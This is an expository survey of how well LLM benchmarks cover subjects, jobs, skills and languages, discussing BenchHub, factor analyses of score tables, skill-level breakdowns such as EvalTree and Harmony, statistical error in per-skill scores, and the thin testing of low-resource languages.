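Korean MMLU shares its name and format with English MMLU, but 76.1% of its questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics, while English MMLU leans towards the humanities and social science. Science and the humanities make up nearly equal shares of the Korean test, so technology and engineering must make up about half of it. A model that does worse on Korean MMLU than on English MMLU may be weak at engineering rather than at Korean.

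### How the mix of questions changes the ranking

BenchHub tested 15 models on 32,954 English items to see how much the mix of subjects matters. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%), one model was better at science and the other was better at art and sports. Some of these differences are tiny, but in ten pairs both leads were at least five points. In nine of those ten, a Mistral model was better at art and sports, and a Qwen or Olmo model was better at science. Such a consistent pattern suggests a real difference between model families.

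Labelling errors are unlikely to have created the reversals, because mislabelling mixes the subjects together and makes the rankings more alike. When the team scrambled 30% of the subject labels, the share of pairs that changed order fell to between 16% and 19%.

The team also compared pairs of models whose overall scores were within five points of each other. The median gap in overall score was only 1.24 points. They then averaged each pair's absolute gaps on the six subjects, and the median of these averages was 4.70 points. The same calculation gave 5.02 points for the three skills and 4.49 for cultural focus.

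Qwen3-14B and Mistral Small 3.2 illustrate the difference. Both scored 66.2% on random samples of the English items.

| Subject | Qwen3-14B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 79.0% | 71.4% | 7.6 |
| Technology | 66.9% | 66.6% | 0.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 65.4% | 68.2% | 2.8 |
| Culture | 55.9% | 63.6% | 7.7 |
| Social intelligence | 53.1% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
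| Art and sports | 45.8% | 61.1% | 15.3 |
| Average gap | | | 6.5 |

A five-point gap is too large to be mostly chance, because with about 5,500 items per subject on average, two equally good models would typically differ by less than one point. It is also more than Qwen3 models gained from roughly doubling in size. On the same random samples, the models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.0%, 62.4%, 66.2% and 68.3%. Someone choosing between two models with equal averages therefore has good reason to check the scores for the subjects they need.

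Still, a five-point gap means one more wrong answer in every 20, a moderate difference rather than a severe hidden weakness. Gaps can be larger in narrower subjects. On music questions, Mistral Small scored 56.2% and Qwen3-14B scored 34.5%.

Some gaps may come from scoring rather than ability. Qwen3-32B got 27.8% on coding questions, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 66.4%. A problem with answer format seems more likely than such a large difference in programming skill. The team found a format problem in Korean, where their scoring program at first failed to extract an answer from 98% of the responses by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Improving the program cut the failure rate to about 1%.

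BenchHub lets users build their own mix of questions, but their choices can determine which model ranks first. For an English legal chatbot, BenchHub gave equal weight to law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B with 69.8%. Qwen3-Next-80B had led on a mix balanced by subject. It also led on the law questions alone, by 66.8% to 63.8%, so a lawyer who cared mostly about legal knowledge would have reason to prefer it.

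A broader mix of questions can also expose a model that has memorised a test. The team deliberately trained a small model on questions from the MATH test set. The model then scored 84% on MATH, ahead of four other models, but 22% on a mix of questions from nine mathematics benchmarks, where it ranked fourth of the five.

### Comparing benchmarks with jobs and everyday use

Finding skills that no benchmark tests requires a list of skills from outside the benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) takes its list from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and compares it with 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in settings such as web browsers and code repositories. The paper selects 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and uses GPT-5 to match them to job families and work activities. Two people checked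 90 of the tasks, with about 90% agreement.

If one matching task is enough to count as coverage, the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of job families (13 of 23) and 85.4% of work activities (35 of 41). A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily cover more. SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix software problems, has 2,294 tasks but covers three job families and seven activities. GDPval has 220 tasks, based on work from many professions, and covers 11 families and 24 activities.

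The benchmarks' balance across types of work is much worse than their coverage. Most of the effort goes into computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. Getting information and working with computers are by far the most common activities, while interacting with other people is rare. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to describe and whose results a program can check.

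Employment isn't necessarily the right standard, however. A benchmark for software agents doesn't need to represent bus drivers in proportion to their numbers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming agents could also help people in other jobs. The shortage of management and legal tasks is harder to defend, because so much of that work is already done on computers.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same 41 work activities but counts only 24 as covered, despite including 452 public benchmarks. The other 17 are physical and managerial. The two studies examine different collections, and this one matches whole benchmarks, rather than individual tasks, to activities. Some of its assignments also look doubtful, such as the nine versions of MMLU and the translation test among the 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others".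 Measured coverage can therefore depend as much on how benchmarks are labelled as on the list of skills.

People may also use AI for only part of their work, so records of their requests to it provide a different standard. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, took tasks that an earlier study of Danish workers had identified as ones ChatGPT could speed up and sorted them into six uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. They then compared these with data on more than four million requests to Claude, concentrating on the 100 most common job tasks, which accounted for just over half of the requests.

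Reviewing work was relevant to 58.9% of the use of those 100 tasks, and structuring data to 4.0%. Miller and Tang found no widely used benchmark that explicitly tested either skill, whether among those that seven AI companies reported for their models or in a wider search. But their definition of reviewing work is broad enough to include correcting errors in software, which SWE-bench tests. The gap is clearer for tasks such as checking the tone of someone's email. Many of the most common requests to Claude involve programming or other technical help, so the proportions may be different for other chatbots.

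A benchmark can cover the right topic and still not match what users want to do with the information. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with questions that people ask language models. The benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations. Counting climate questions would not reveal this gap.

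### When a missing skill is not a weak one

Inspecting content can show that a set of tests has very few items on a skill, or none. It can't show that models are bad at that skill, since they may have learned it without anyone testing it. Inspecting public benchmarks also can't rule out that a company tests the skill privately.

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tried to examine knowledge that benchmark makers hadn't thought to ask about. They had models from three families write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and selected web sources. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, but the difference does not necessarily show a large hidden weakness. The unresolved claims could be inventions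 or obscure facts, and Saeed and Razniewski say they cannot tell which from the evidence.

Coverage gaps may also be a poor guide to where models are weak. Wang and colleagues analysed records of agents attempting benchmark tasks and found that the agents struggled to coordinate with others, which few benchmarks test. The agents also struggled to find and retrieve information, even though getting information is one of the two activities that benchmarks test most. The comparison is rough because different benchmarks often used different agents and models.

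## What statistical analysis of score tables shows about hidden weaknesses

Coverage gaps would matter much less if scores on tested skills predicted performance on untested ones, and there is a good case that they do. Models that do well on one task usually do well on others, so a developer who knows a model's scores on a dozen varied tests may be able to predict most of its other scores. The evidence comes from score tables, which have one row per model and one column per task.

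### The case that tested skills are enough

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means that both tasks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.11 (between judging statements about sport and solving liar puzzles) to 0.93 (between two tasks that involve looking up properties in a list of objects). Chance errors in scores tend to lower correlations, so the underlying abilities may be more closely related than the scores.

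Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain such correlations. Psychologists developed it to study human abilities and personality. It treats each score as a weighted sum:

score on a task = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + a part specific to the task

Each model has its own value for each factor, and each task has its own loadings, which measure how strongly its scores rise with each factor. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every task has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In the simplest version, the factors are uncorrelated. An invented example with four tasks might look like this:

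| Task | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Variation the factors explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% |
| Physics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 68% |
| Summarising | 0.1 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Polite refusals | 0.3 | 0.5 | 34% |

The last column is the sum of the squared loadings. Multiplying two tasks' loadings factor by factor and adding the results gives the correlation between them. For algebra and physics, that is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for algebra and summarising it is 0.18. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and find loadings that reproduce them. They then name each factor based on the tasks with the highest loadings, so factor 1 might become "quantitative reasoning".

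Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, did this for 60 models and 44 tasks. They found eight factors:

- general language understanding
- judging whether one sentence follows from another, together with bias
- reading and summarising long documents
- following instructions truthfully
- specialist knowledge, such as medicine and law
- social and ethical judgement
- precision with facts and numbers
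- graduate-level reasoning

Together, the eight factors explain at least 62% of the variation between models on every task. They also changed little when the team removed 30% of the models or any single task.

Some of the 44 tasks are nearly redundant because results on the other tasks predict theirs so well. The clearest cases are SST-2 and IMDB, which both test whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, and HellaSwag, which tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and GPQA add more new information.

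The team also tested how few tasks a new model needs to take. They left out 20 models one at a time, used each model's scores on 12 tasks to estimate its factors, and reconstructed its results on all 44 tasks. The mean squared error was 0.095, a typical miss of about 0.3 standard deviations on the rescaled scores. If 12 tasks are enough to estimate results on all 44, adding another task may provide little new information.

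### Why a correlation can't rule out a weak skill

Factor analysis can only find factors that the tasks in the table share. In the study by Maimon and colleagues, no task has a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variation in scores on any task. This could mean that ethical judgement rarely affects scores, or that few of the 44 tasks call for it. A table with forty ethics tests and four mathematics tests would probably give a very different list of factors. The team leaves multilingual benchmarks to future work and notes that skills may be structured differently there.

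Predicting scores on a task also requires some results on that task. Maimon and colleagues can predict how most models will do on a new task, but only after running 12 models on it. Kearns predicted how the strongest 20% of models would do on a left-out BBH task, after using the other 80% to learn how that task related to the rest. Neither method can predict results for a skill that no model has been tested on.

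The predictions are also worse for newer models. When Maimon and colleagues estimated the factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to up to 12 newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42, which means the predictions typically missed by about 0.6 standard deviations. They conclude that newer models mostly improve on the same eight factors and that no new factors are needed to describe them. That may be right, but developers mainly want predictions for new models, for which the method is least accurate.

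Even a high correlation between two tasks doesn't limit how weak a single model can be on one of them. Suppose the correlation is 0.64 and scores on each task have a standard deviation of 15 points. Predictions of one score from the other would typically miss by 15 × √(1 − 0.64²), or about 11.5 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, about one model in 40 would score at least 23 points below its prediction, or about 110 models in a table of 4,395. With a correlation of 0.9, one in 40 would still fall short by 13 points or more.

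Part of the correlation also comes from differences in model size. The models in Kearns's table range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on everything. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Leading models are likely to be large, so a buyer choosing between two of them can infer less about one score from another than if the correlation were 0.64.

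How an analysis treats model size also affects the factors it finds. In a standard analysis, Kearns found one dominant factor that rose with model size and accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model, in which a language model's size influences its capabilities, and its scores reflect both those capabilities and measurement error. This analysis found three factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

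Kearns argues that separating size from capability removes a factor that was a stand-in for size. But a version of the analysis that left out size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), as long as it assumed a curved rather than a straight-line relationship between ability and score, so the curve seems to have made most of the difference. Because the number and strength of the factors depend on choices like this, they are a useful summary of a score table but not a definitive list of what models can do.

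The structured model also had a lower average error than an established method when predicting scores on left-out tasks (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56. Scores on other tasks therefore help a lot in predicting scores on a left-out task, though it's unclear which method uses them best.

Correlations between scores can also fail when developers train a model for the tests. The correlations come from models that usually improved on several tasks together, but thousands of training examples resembling one benchmark could raise its score without improving related skills. BenchHub's experiment with a model trained on MATH's own questions is an extreme case. Even without such training, skill estimates from some benchmarks may not apply to others. The estimates that *SkillEval* derived from three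 other benchmarks failed on IFEval but remained useful for MuSR.

### Breaking scores down by skill

A good average can hide a weak skill, which is a reason to score each skill separately. The early breakdown of MATH did this by topic. Newer methods use language models to find narrower skills, including some that appear in several benchmarks.

In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each of 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, most of which include images. GPT-4o also named the skill behind each step at several levels of detail, such as "visual recognition" and "treble clef recognition". Items that share a skill form a "skill slice", and 278 slices had at least 100 items. Human checkers judged 95.7% of 640 sampled skill labels relevant. In a larger check by other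 language models, the labels were about as accurate on items that GPT-4o got wrong as on those it got right.

Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored within 0.4 points of one another overall. But Gemini scored 18 points higher than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19 points lower at applying constitutional law. GPT-4o was 16.7 points ahead at identifying traffic signals.

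Moayeri and colleagues tested whether such differences would hold on other questions by sending each item to the model with the best record on its skills, excluding the item itself from that record. This raised accuracy by about three points compared with using any single model. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gain was between 3.5 and 6.8 points. The gain is good evidence that the models have different strengths, although simply sorting questions by subject, such as science or law, might have produced some of it.

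*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree, which avoids having to choose one level of detail in advance. A language model describes the skill each item needs, and a clustering algorithm repeatedly divides the items into groups with similar descriptions. A language model then names each group. Working down from the top of the tree, the method tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a model is weak at algebra only because it is weak at abstract algebra, the method should report the narrower skill.

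On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those on using trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues also tested EvalTree on artificial results in which they had planted ten weaknesses, and it generally recovered them better than two earlier methods did. When they generated training data for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found improved the model's MATH score 2.5 times as much as the same amount of general mathematics data.

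A low score may also reflect how people judge the answers. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena and found that two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked above GPT-4 on a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4 ranked low because of these preferences, and its developers might have considered the refusals correct.

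### Disabling parts of a model

Skill slices and EvalTree both depend on a language model's description of what an item requires. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) instead tried to identify the abilities a benchmark uses by damaging a model and measuring the change in its score. They chose ten abilities, including deduction, arithmetic and recalling details from a passage, and generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For each ability, they estimated which of the model's parameters mattered most on those questions. They then set the top 1.024% of the parameters in one type of layer to zero and ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks.

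Their impact score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − score from guessing)

A score of 1 means the damage reduces the model to guessing, and 0 means it has no effect. By this measure, most of the benchmarks use several abilities. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, relies more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction.

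However, the results for Llama 3.1 8B raise doubts about whether the damage is specific to one ability. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and NQ-Open of factual questions. The impact scores are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Original score | Without parameters for recalling a passage | Without parameters for quantitative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3% | 73.5% (0.05) | 74.2% (0.04) |
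| NQ-Open | 17.9% | 12.0% (0.33) | 13.6% (0.24) |

Removing the parameters for quantitative reasoning had six times as much impact on the factual questions as on the mathematics problems, and scores on the factual questions also fell more in percentage points. Those parameters probably have other functions too, such as helping the model produce a short answer in the right form. The experiment supports the view that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it requires, but its profiles of individual benchmarks are much less certain. Kim and colleagues tested only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

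### Harmony, a single number for uneven performance

A long skill profile is hard to compare across models and benchmarks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore propose Harmony, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how evenly a benchmark's items are spread over its subdomains with how evenly a model performs on them. If subdomain i has a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the calculation has three steps:

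1. Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), where μ is the benchmark average. K is 1 for a subdomain at the average and falls quickly as its accuracy moves away from it. The bandwidth b sets how quickly, and it depends on how spread out the accuracies are.
2. pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ, which makes the weights add up to 1.
3. Harmony = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k, where k is the number of subdomains. This is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal.

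In the invented benchmark from the first section, skills A, B and C make up 60%, 35% and 5% of the items, and the model scores 90%, 80% and 20% on them. The benchmark's Harmony is about 0.62. The score on C is so far below the 83% average that C's weight is practically zero. If the model scored 83% on all three skills, Harmony would be 0.75, and it would reach 1 only if the three also had equal numbers of items. Skill D has no items, so it doesn't enter the calculation.

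The formula can give strange results when there are only a few subdomains. If the developers raise accuracy on C from 20% to 90%, performance becomes much more even, but Harmony falls from 0.62 to 0.25. This happens because two of the three accuracies are now identical, which shrinks the bandwidth to its minimum of 0.02 and makes B's modest shortfall count as a huge one. Anyone using Harmony should therefore also check the separate accuracies, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend.

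They calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. To find the subdomains, they grouped items for which a model gave similar probabilities to the possible answers. They then removed near-duplicate items to make the benchmarks more balanced. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, barely changed, while scores on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical research questions, shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. This contrast is partly due to the procedure, which removes up to half the items from a low-Harmony benchmark and as few as 5% from a high-Harmony one. Still, the results show that a score can depend heavily on how many similar questions a benchmark includes.

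Larger models did not generally perform more evenly. Harmony rose with size in the Gemma and OLMo families and fell in the Qwen and Llama families. In two OLMo 2 models, harmony rose over most of training while average accuracy changed little, so a nearly flat average can hide progress on weak subdomains as well as failures.

### Margins of error and false alarms

Breaking a score down leaves fewer items for each skill, so chance has a larger effect. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

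1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 31 points either way with 10 items, 10 points with 100, and 5 points with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The formula is only a rough guide for very small samples. It also assumes that the items are independent, so ten questions about the same passage may provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Testing many skills for weaknesses also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 normal skills, so testing 100 normal skills will produce about five. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

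The most extreme results are the least trustworthy. If a model had a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and a benchmark tested 100 skills with 100 separate items each, the lowest skill score would typically be about 37% and the highest about 63%, a gap of 26 points for a model with no strengths or weaknesses. GPT-4o mini's scores on combinations and trigonometry differ by the same amount, so that gap can't establish a weakness without the number of items in each group and the number of groups searched.

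A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of skills. With 100 skills and 100 items each, a score near 50% would then count as unusual only if it were about 17 points from the expected value, rather than 10. This prevents most false alarms but misses more real weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of tests in EvalTree, but suggest taking it into account when choosing the threshold.

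The same problem affects the skill slices. If a slice has only 100 items and the models' errors are independent, chance alone would put one model 18 points above or below the average of two others at most about once in 300 comparisons. But Moayeri and colleagues compared each of the three models on about 300 skills, so a few such gaps would not be surprising. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the slices were larger. It would also be less likely if the models tended to miss the same questions, because those questions would affect all their scores in the same way.

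Nearly all of Gemini's weaknesses were in law, but that pattern could still be due to chance. Each item has about 15 skill labels, and one law question can count towards several legal skills, so a few dozen unlucky answers could lower many of those scores together. The gain from choosing a model by its record on similar questions is stronger evidence, because that experiment tested the skill scores on items that had not contributed to them. Developers can check any suspected weakness in the same way, by writing new questions on that skill and testing the model again.

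### When hard items look like a weak skill

A low score can be reliable without indicating a weak skill. If the trigonometry questions in MATH are harder than the questions about combinations, every model may score lower on them. The 27% to 74% range of MATH scores by topic could likewise reflect differences in difficulty, skill, or both. EvalTree's test doesn't separate the two, because it compares accuracy with a threshold without adjusting for difficulty. Adding more questions doesn't separate them either, since it only measures the low score more precisely.

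Comparing models on the same questions does help. Kim and colleagues give scores for two small models on NQ-Open and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.7% | 4.7% |

Both models score far lower on NQ-Open than on CommonsenseQA, so Llama's 17.9% on NQ-Open isn't evidence of a weakness specific to Llama. NQ-Open is harder partly because models have to produce the answer themselves and match an accepted wording exactly. But Qwen leads Llama by 5.6 points on CommonsenseQA and trails it by 13.2 points on NQ-Open. The difference in difficulty can't explain that reversal, because both models faced the same questions. Qwen may know fewer of the facts, or the scoring program may more often reject its correct answers because of their wording.

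A low score on one skill can also come from weakness in another skill that the same items require. If most questions about musical intervals begin with a picture of notes, a model that can't read the notes will seem weak at music theory even if it isn't. Moayeri and colleagues tested for this by turning single steps of the written solutions into separate questions, such as which notes appear in the picture. They asked each question five times and checked for contradictory answers, which can't all be right. Models gave contradictory answers more often on skills with low slice scores, with a correlation of −0.675, so many of those low scores probably did reflect the skill in question.

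However, comparing models can't reveal a weakness they all share, because a ranking puts one model first even if all of them do badly. Every model that Moayeri and colleagues tested contradicted itself more often than not on questions about naming musical notes, judging where someone is looking and counting objects.

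## Languages: how thinly most are tested and trained

Developers often advertise how many languages a model supports, and benchmark makers how many languages a test includes. These counts mean little without knowing which tasks they cover. A model may translate Igbo well but fail at maths problems in Igbo, and a translation test in 200 languages would not reveal it. Developers sometimes don't even list the languages. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B supports 201 languages, but the company does not disclose which ones, as Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Multilingual Bridges*.

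Coverage is easier to judge as a grid, with languages down the side and tasks across the top. Mofakhami and colleagues tested models on six benchmarks that together include about 60 languages. Part of their grid looks like this:

| Language | School maths | Advanced maths | Commonsense | Following instructions | Open-ended writing | Cultural reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested | tested |
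| Swahili | tested | tested | tested | tested | | |
| Yoruba | tested | | tested | tested | | tested |
| Hausa | tested | | tested | | | |
| Wolof | tested | | | | | |
| Igbo | | | tested | | | |

Only Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Thai appear in all six benchmarks, and just over half the cells in the full grid are empty. Benchmarks outside these six fill some of those gaps. But anyone who read only that the study covered 60 languages could easily assume that it tested Wolof as thoroughly as Japanese.

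### What multilingual benchmarks test

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps on a larger scale in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* by auditing 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of each dataset from the papers, and the team checked them by hand. They mostly count rows, where one row is one dataset in one language, so a dataset in thirty languages adds thirty rows.

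The audit groups languages by how much digital text and labelled data they have. The 10 best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 task types, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for one to three. In the lowest group, translation makes up 29% of the rows and sentiment analysis or other classification 25%, while coding, safety and instruction following each make up 1%.

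Safety tests are scarce in every language, and low-resource languages have almost none. Uppadhyay and colleagues count only about 25 safety rows in the whole collection, nearly all for better-resourced languages. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because they also report that safety accounts for 7% of the 360 rows for the best-resourced languages, which would be about 25 rows in that group alone.

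The audit is also inconsistent about how many languages appear in only one dataset. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the number at 48 of 219 and give the share as 37% in one place and 36% in another. But 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% would be about 79 languages. The higher percentages may count languages found in only one benchmark, which can contain several datasets. Until the team clarifies this, the safest reading is that at least a fifth of the languages depend on a single dataset.

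The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. About 15 of the 51 are specific to Indian languages, which may be why Hindi is among the most frequently tested. Adding more African or Pacific benchmarks would change the ranking, but it probably would not close the gap between 14 task types and one to three. The audit found tests for two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages.

Developers publish results for few of the existing multilingual tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the public reports for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% gave no results on any multilingual dataset. The three most popular datasets each appeared in only four reports.

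### How the tests changed between 2021 and 2024

In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a much larger collection of 2,024 papers published between 2021 and 2024, leaving out English-only benchmarks and translation datasets. English was still the most common language, followed by others with plenty of data, such as Chinese, Spanish, French and German.

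Over those four years, the number of datasets with more than 100,000 examples rose from 104 to 304. Question answering and reading comprehension became much more common, but text classification remained the most frequent task. Of the papers, 66.5% used only tasks where models choose among labels or answers, and 23.5% used only tasks where models produce text.

That is a poor match for what people ask chatbots to do. Wu and colleagues found that writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of Chatbot Arena requests in six widely spoken languages. The sources of the text are also narrow. News accounts for 17% of the benchmarks and social media for 13.3%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law.

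Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2025) found in *The Multilingual Mind* that mathematics, law and common sense made up 54% of multilingual reasoning benchmarks, and that none was dedicated to finance or healthcare.

### How translated tests mislead

Translating existing tests is the cheapest way to fill gaps in language coverage. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the rows are translations from English, 36% are original and 8% are partly adapted. Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of benchmarks are not translated. The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues count each benchmark once, while one English test translated into forty languages adds forty rows to the audit. About 20% of the audit's rows are original for the languages with the fewest resources, compared with about 40% for those with the most.

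A translated test keeps the subject matter of the original. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek et al., 2025) cites an analysis of MMLU, an English exam benchmark that many teams have translated. The analysis found that 28% of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. In a Swahili translation, most of the geographical questions would still be about those regions, and few would be about East Africa, where most Swahili speakers live.

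Tests written for local users can be more informative than translated ones. For Chinese, Wu and colleagues found that scores on CMMLU, a localised benchmark, had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of the models, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated tests. Translation seems to do less harm in mathematics, where the right answer is usually the same number in every language. MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated from English, was among the tests whose scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 with human judgments.

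Translation can also introduce errors into a test that lower models' scores. An instruction to reply in capital letters makes no sense in Japanese, which has none, and a mistranslated quantity can make a maths problem impossible to solve. On MGSM, models usually score lower in other languages than in English. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that correcting the data and the scoring made this gap significantly smaller, and that for some languages it disappeared, especially with large models.

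Leaked questions, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. A model trained on the English original of a test may reproduce the answers when given a translation. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in seven models by comparing their performance on original items and on nine paraphrases of each. A model that does markedly better with the original wording was probably trained on it. They flagged signs of memorisation in 45.5% of model-language pairs on MGSM and 67.9% on PAWS-X, a 2019 test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

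On several newer tests, they flagged fewer than 5%, no more than chance would produce at the significance level they used. One of these was Global MMLU, which is based on the English MMLU, so a translated test isn't necessarily compromised. But the method is less reliable for low-resource languages, because it depends on another language model to write good paraphrases. A low rate of suspected leaks in Wolof could mean that the paraphrases were poor.

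### Where models fail

Gaps in testing are worrying partly because models do worse in the neglected languages. Until recently, researchers couldn't test models on even basic vocabulary in most of the world's written languages. Chang and Bafna (2025) built *ChiKhaPo* to do this, using existing dictionaries and collections of text. Its simplest task, translating single words into or out of English, covers 2,746 languages. Other tasks place the word in a sentence but cover fewer languages.

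Six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on 101 languages, all had considerable trouble when tested. They scored significantly lower in most low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and they were better at understanding words than at producing them. One model, asked for the Basque word for "win", answered with the Spanish word "ganar".

The dictionaries are a weakness of the benchmark. The expected answer in the Basque example is "aurrea hartu", which is closer to "get ahead" than to "win". Models can also lose points for valid synonyms that the dictionaries omit. Still, the word scores correlate strongly with the quality of full translations (0.87 into English and 0.77 out of it), so they probably measure something useful. However, the six models are small and old by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about today's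 leading systems.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares six model families on a test where guessing would give 50%. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, scored 98.86% on the best-resourced languages. On the languages with few or no resources, every model scored between 60% and 69%. An average dominated by major languages would hide this gap almost completely.

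The strongest commercial models hold up better. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, includes a task on which Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. It also measures translation with an error score, where lower is better:

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4 | 3.5 |
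| Llama 3.1 8B | | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | | 17.6 |

The two small open models are much older, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of age, size and training data. It does show that a language can be hard for one model and fairly easy for another.

A model's performance depends as much on the task as on the language. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of texts in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic about as well as in English. Translation was harder, since it requires a model to write the language as well as understand it. This makes the narrow testing of low-resource languages a more serious problem, because classification makes up a quarter of the audit's rows for the lowest group, and good results on it may hide an inability to write.

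Mofakhami and colleagues give an example of a model that does well on one task in other languages and poorly on another. They compared three models trained to reason in the user's language. M-Thinker-7B was trained on mathematics in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Magistral Small is a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, and Tiny Aya L2-Thinker, the team's own model, has 3.35 billion parameters. A language model graded the models' writing, and the team rescaled the grades to a 0–100 scale.

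| Model | Advanced maths, English | Advanced maths, other languages | Writing, English | Writing, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Thinker-7B | 42.6 | 32.6 | 90.7 | 30.0 |
| Magistral Small | 32.1 | 15.9 | 97.8 | 80.8 |
| Tiny Aya L2-Thinker | 16.9 | 11.1 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

M-Thinker did best at mathematics in languages other than English and by far the worst at writing in them. Nothing in its maths scores or its English writing score suggested this weakness. Mofakhami and colleagues attribute it to the model's narrow training on mathematics, which is plausible. But they don't report how well the model wrote before that training, so it may already have written poorly.

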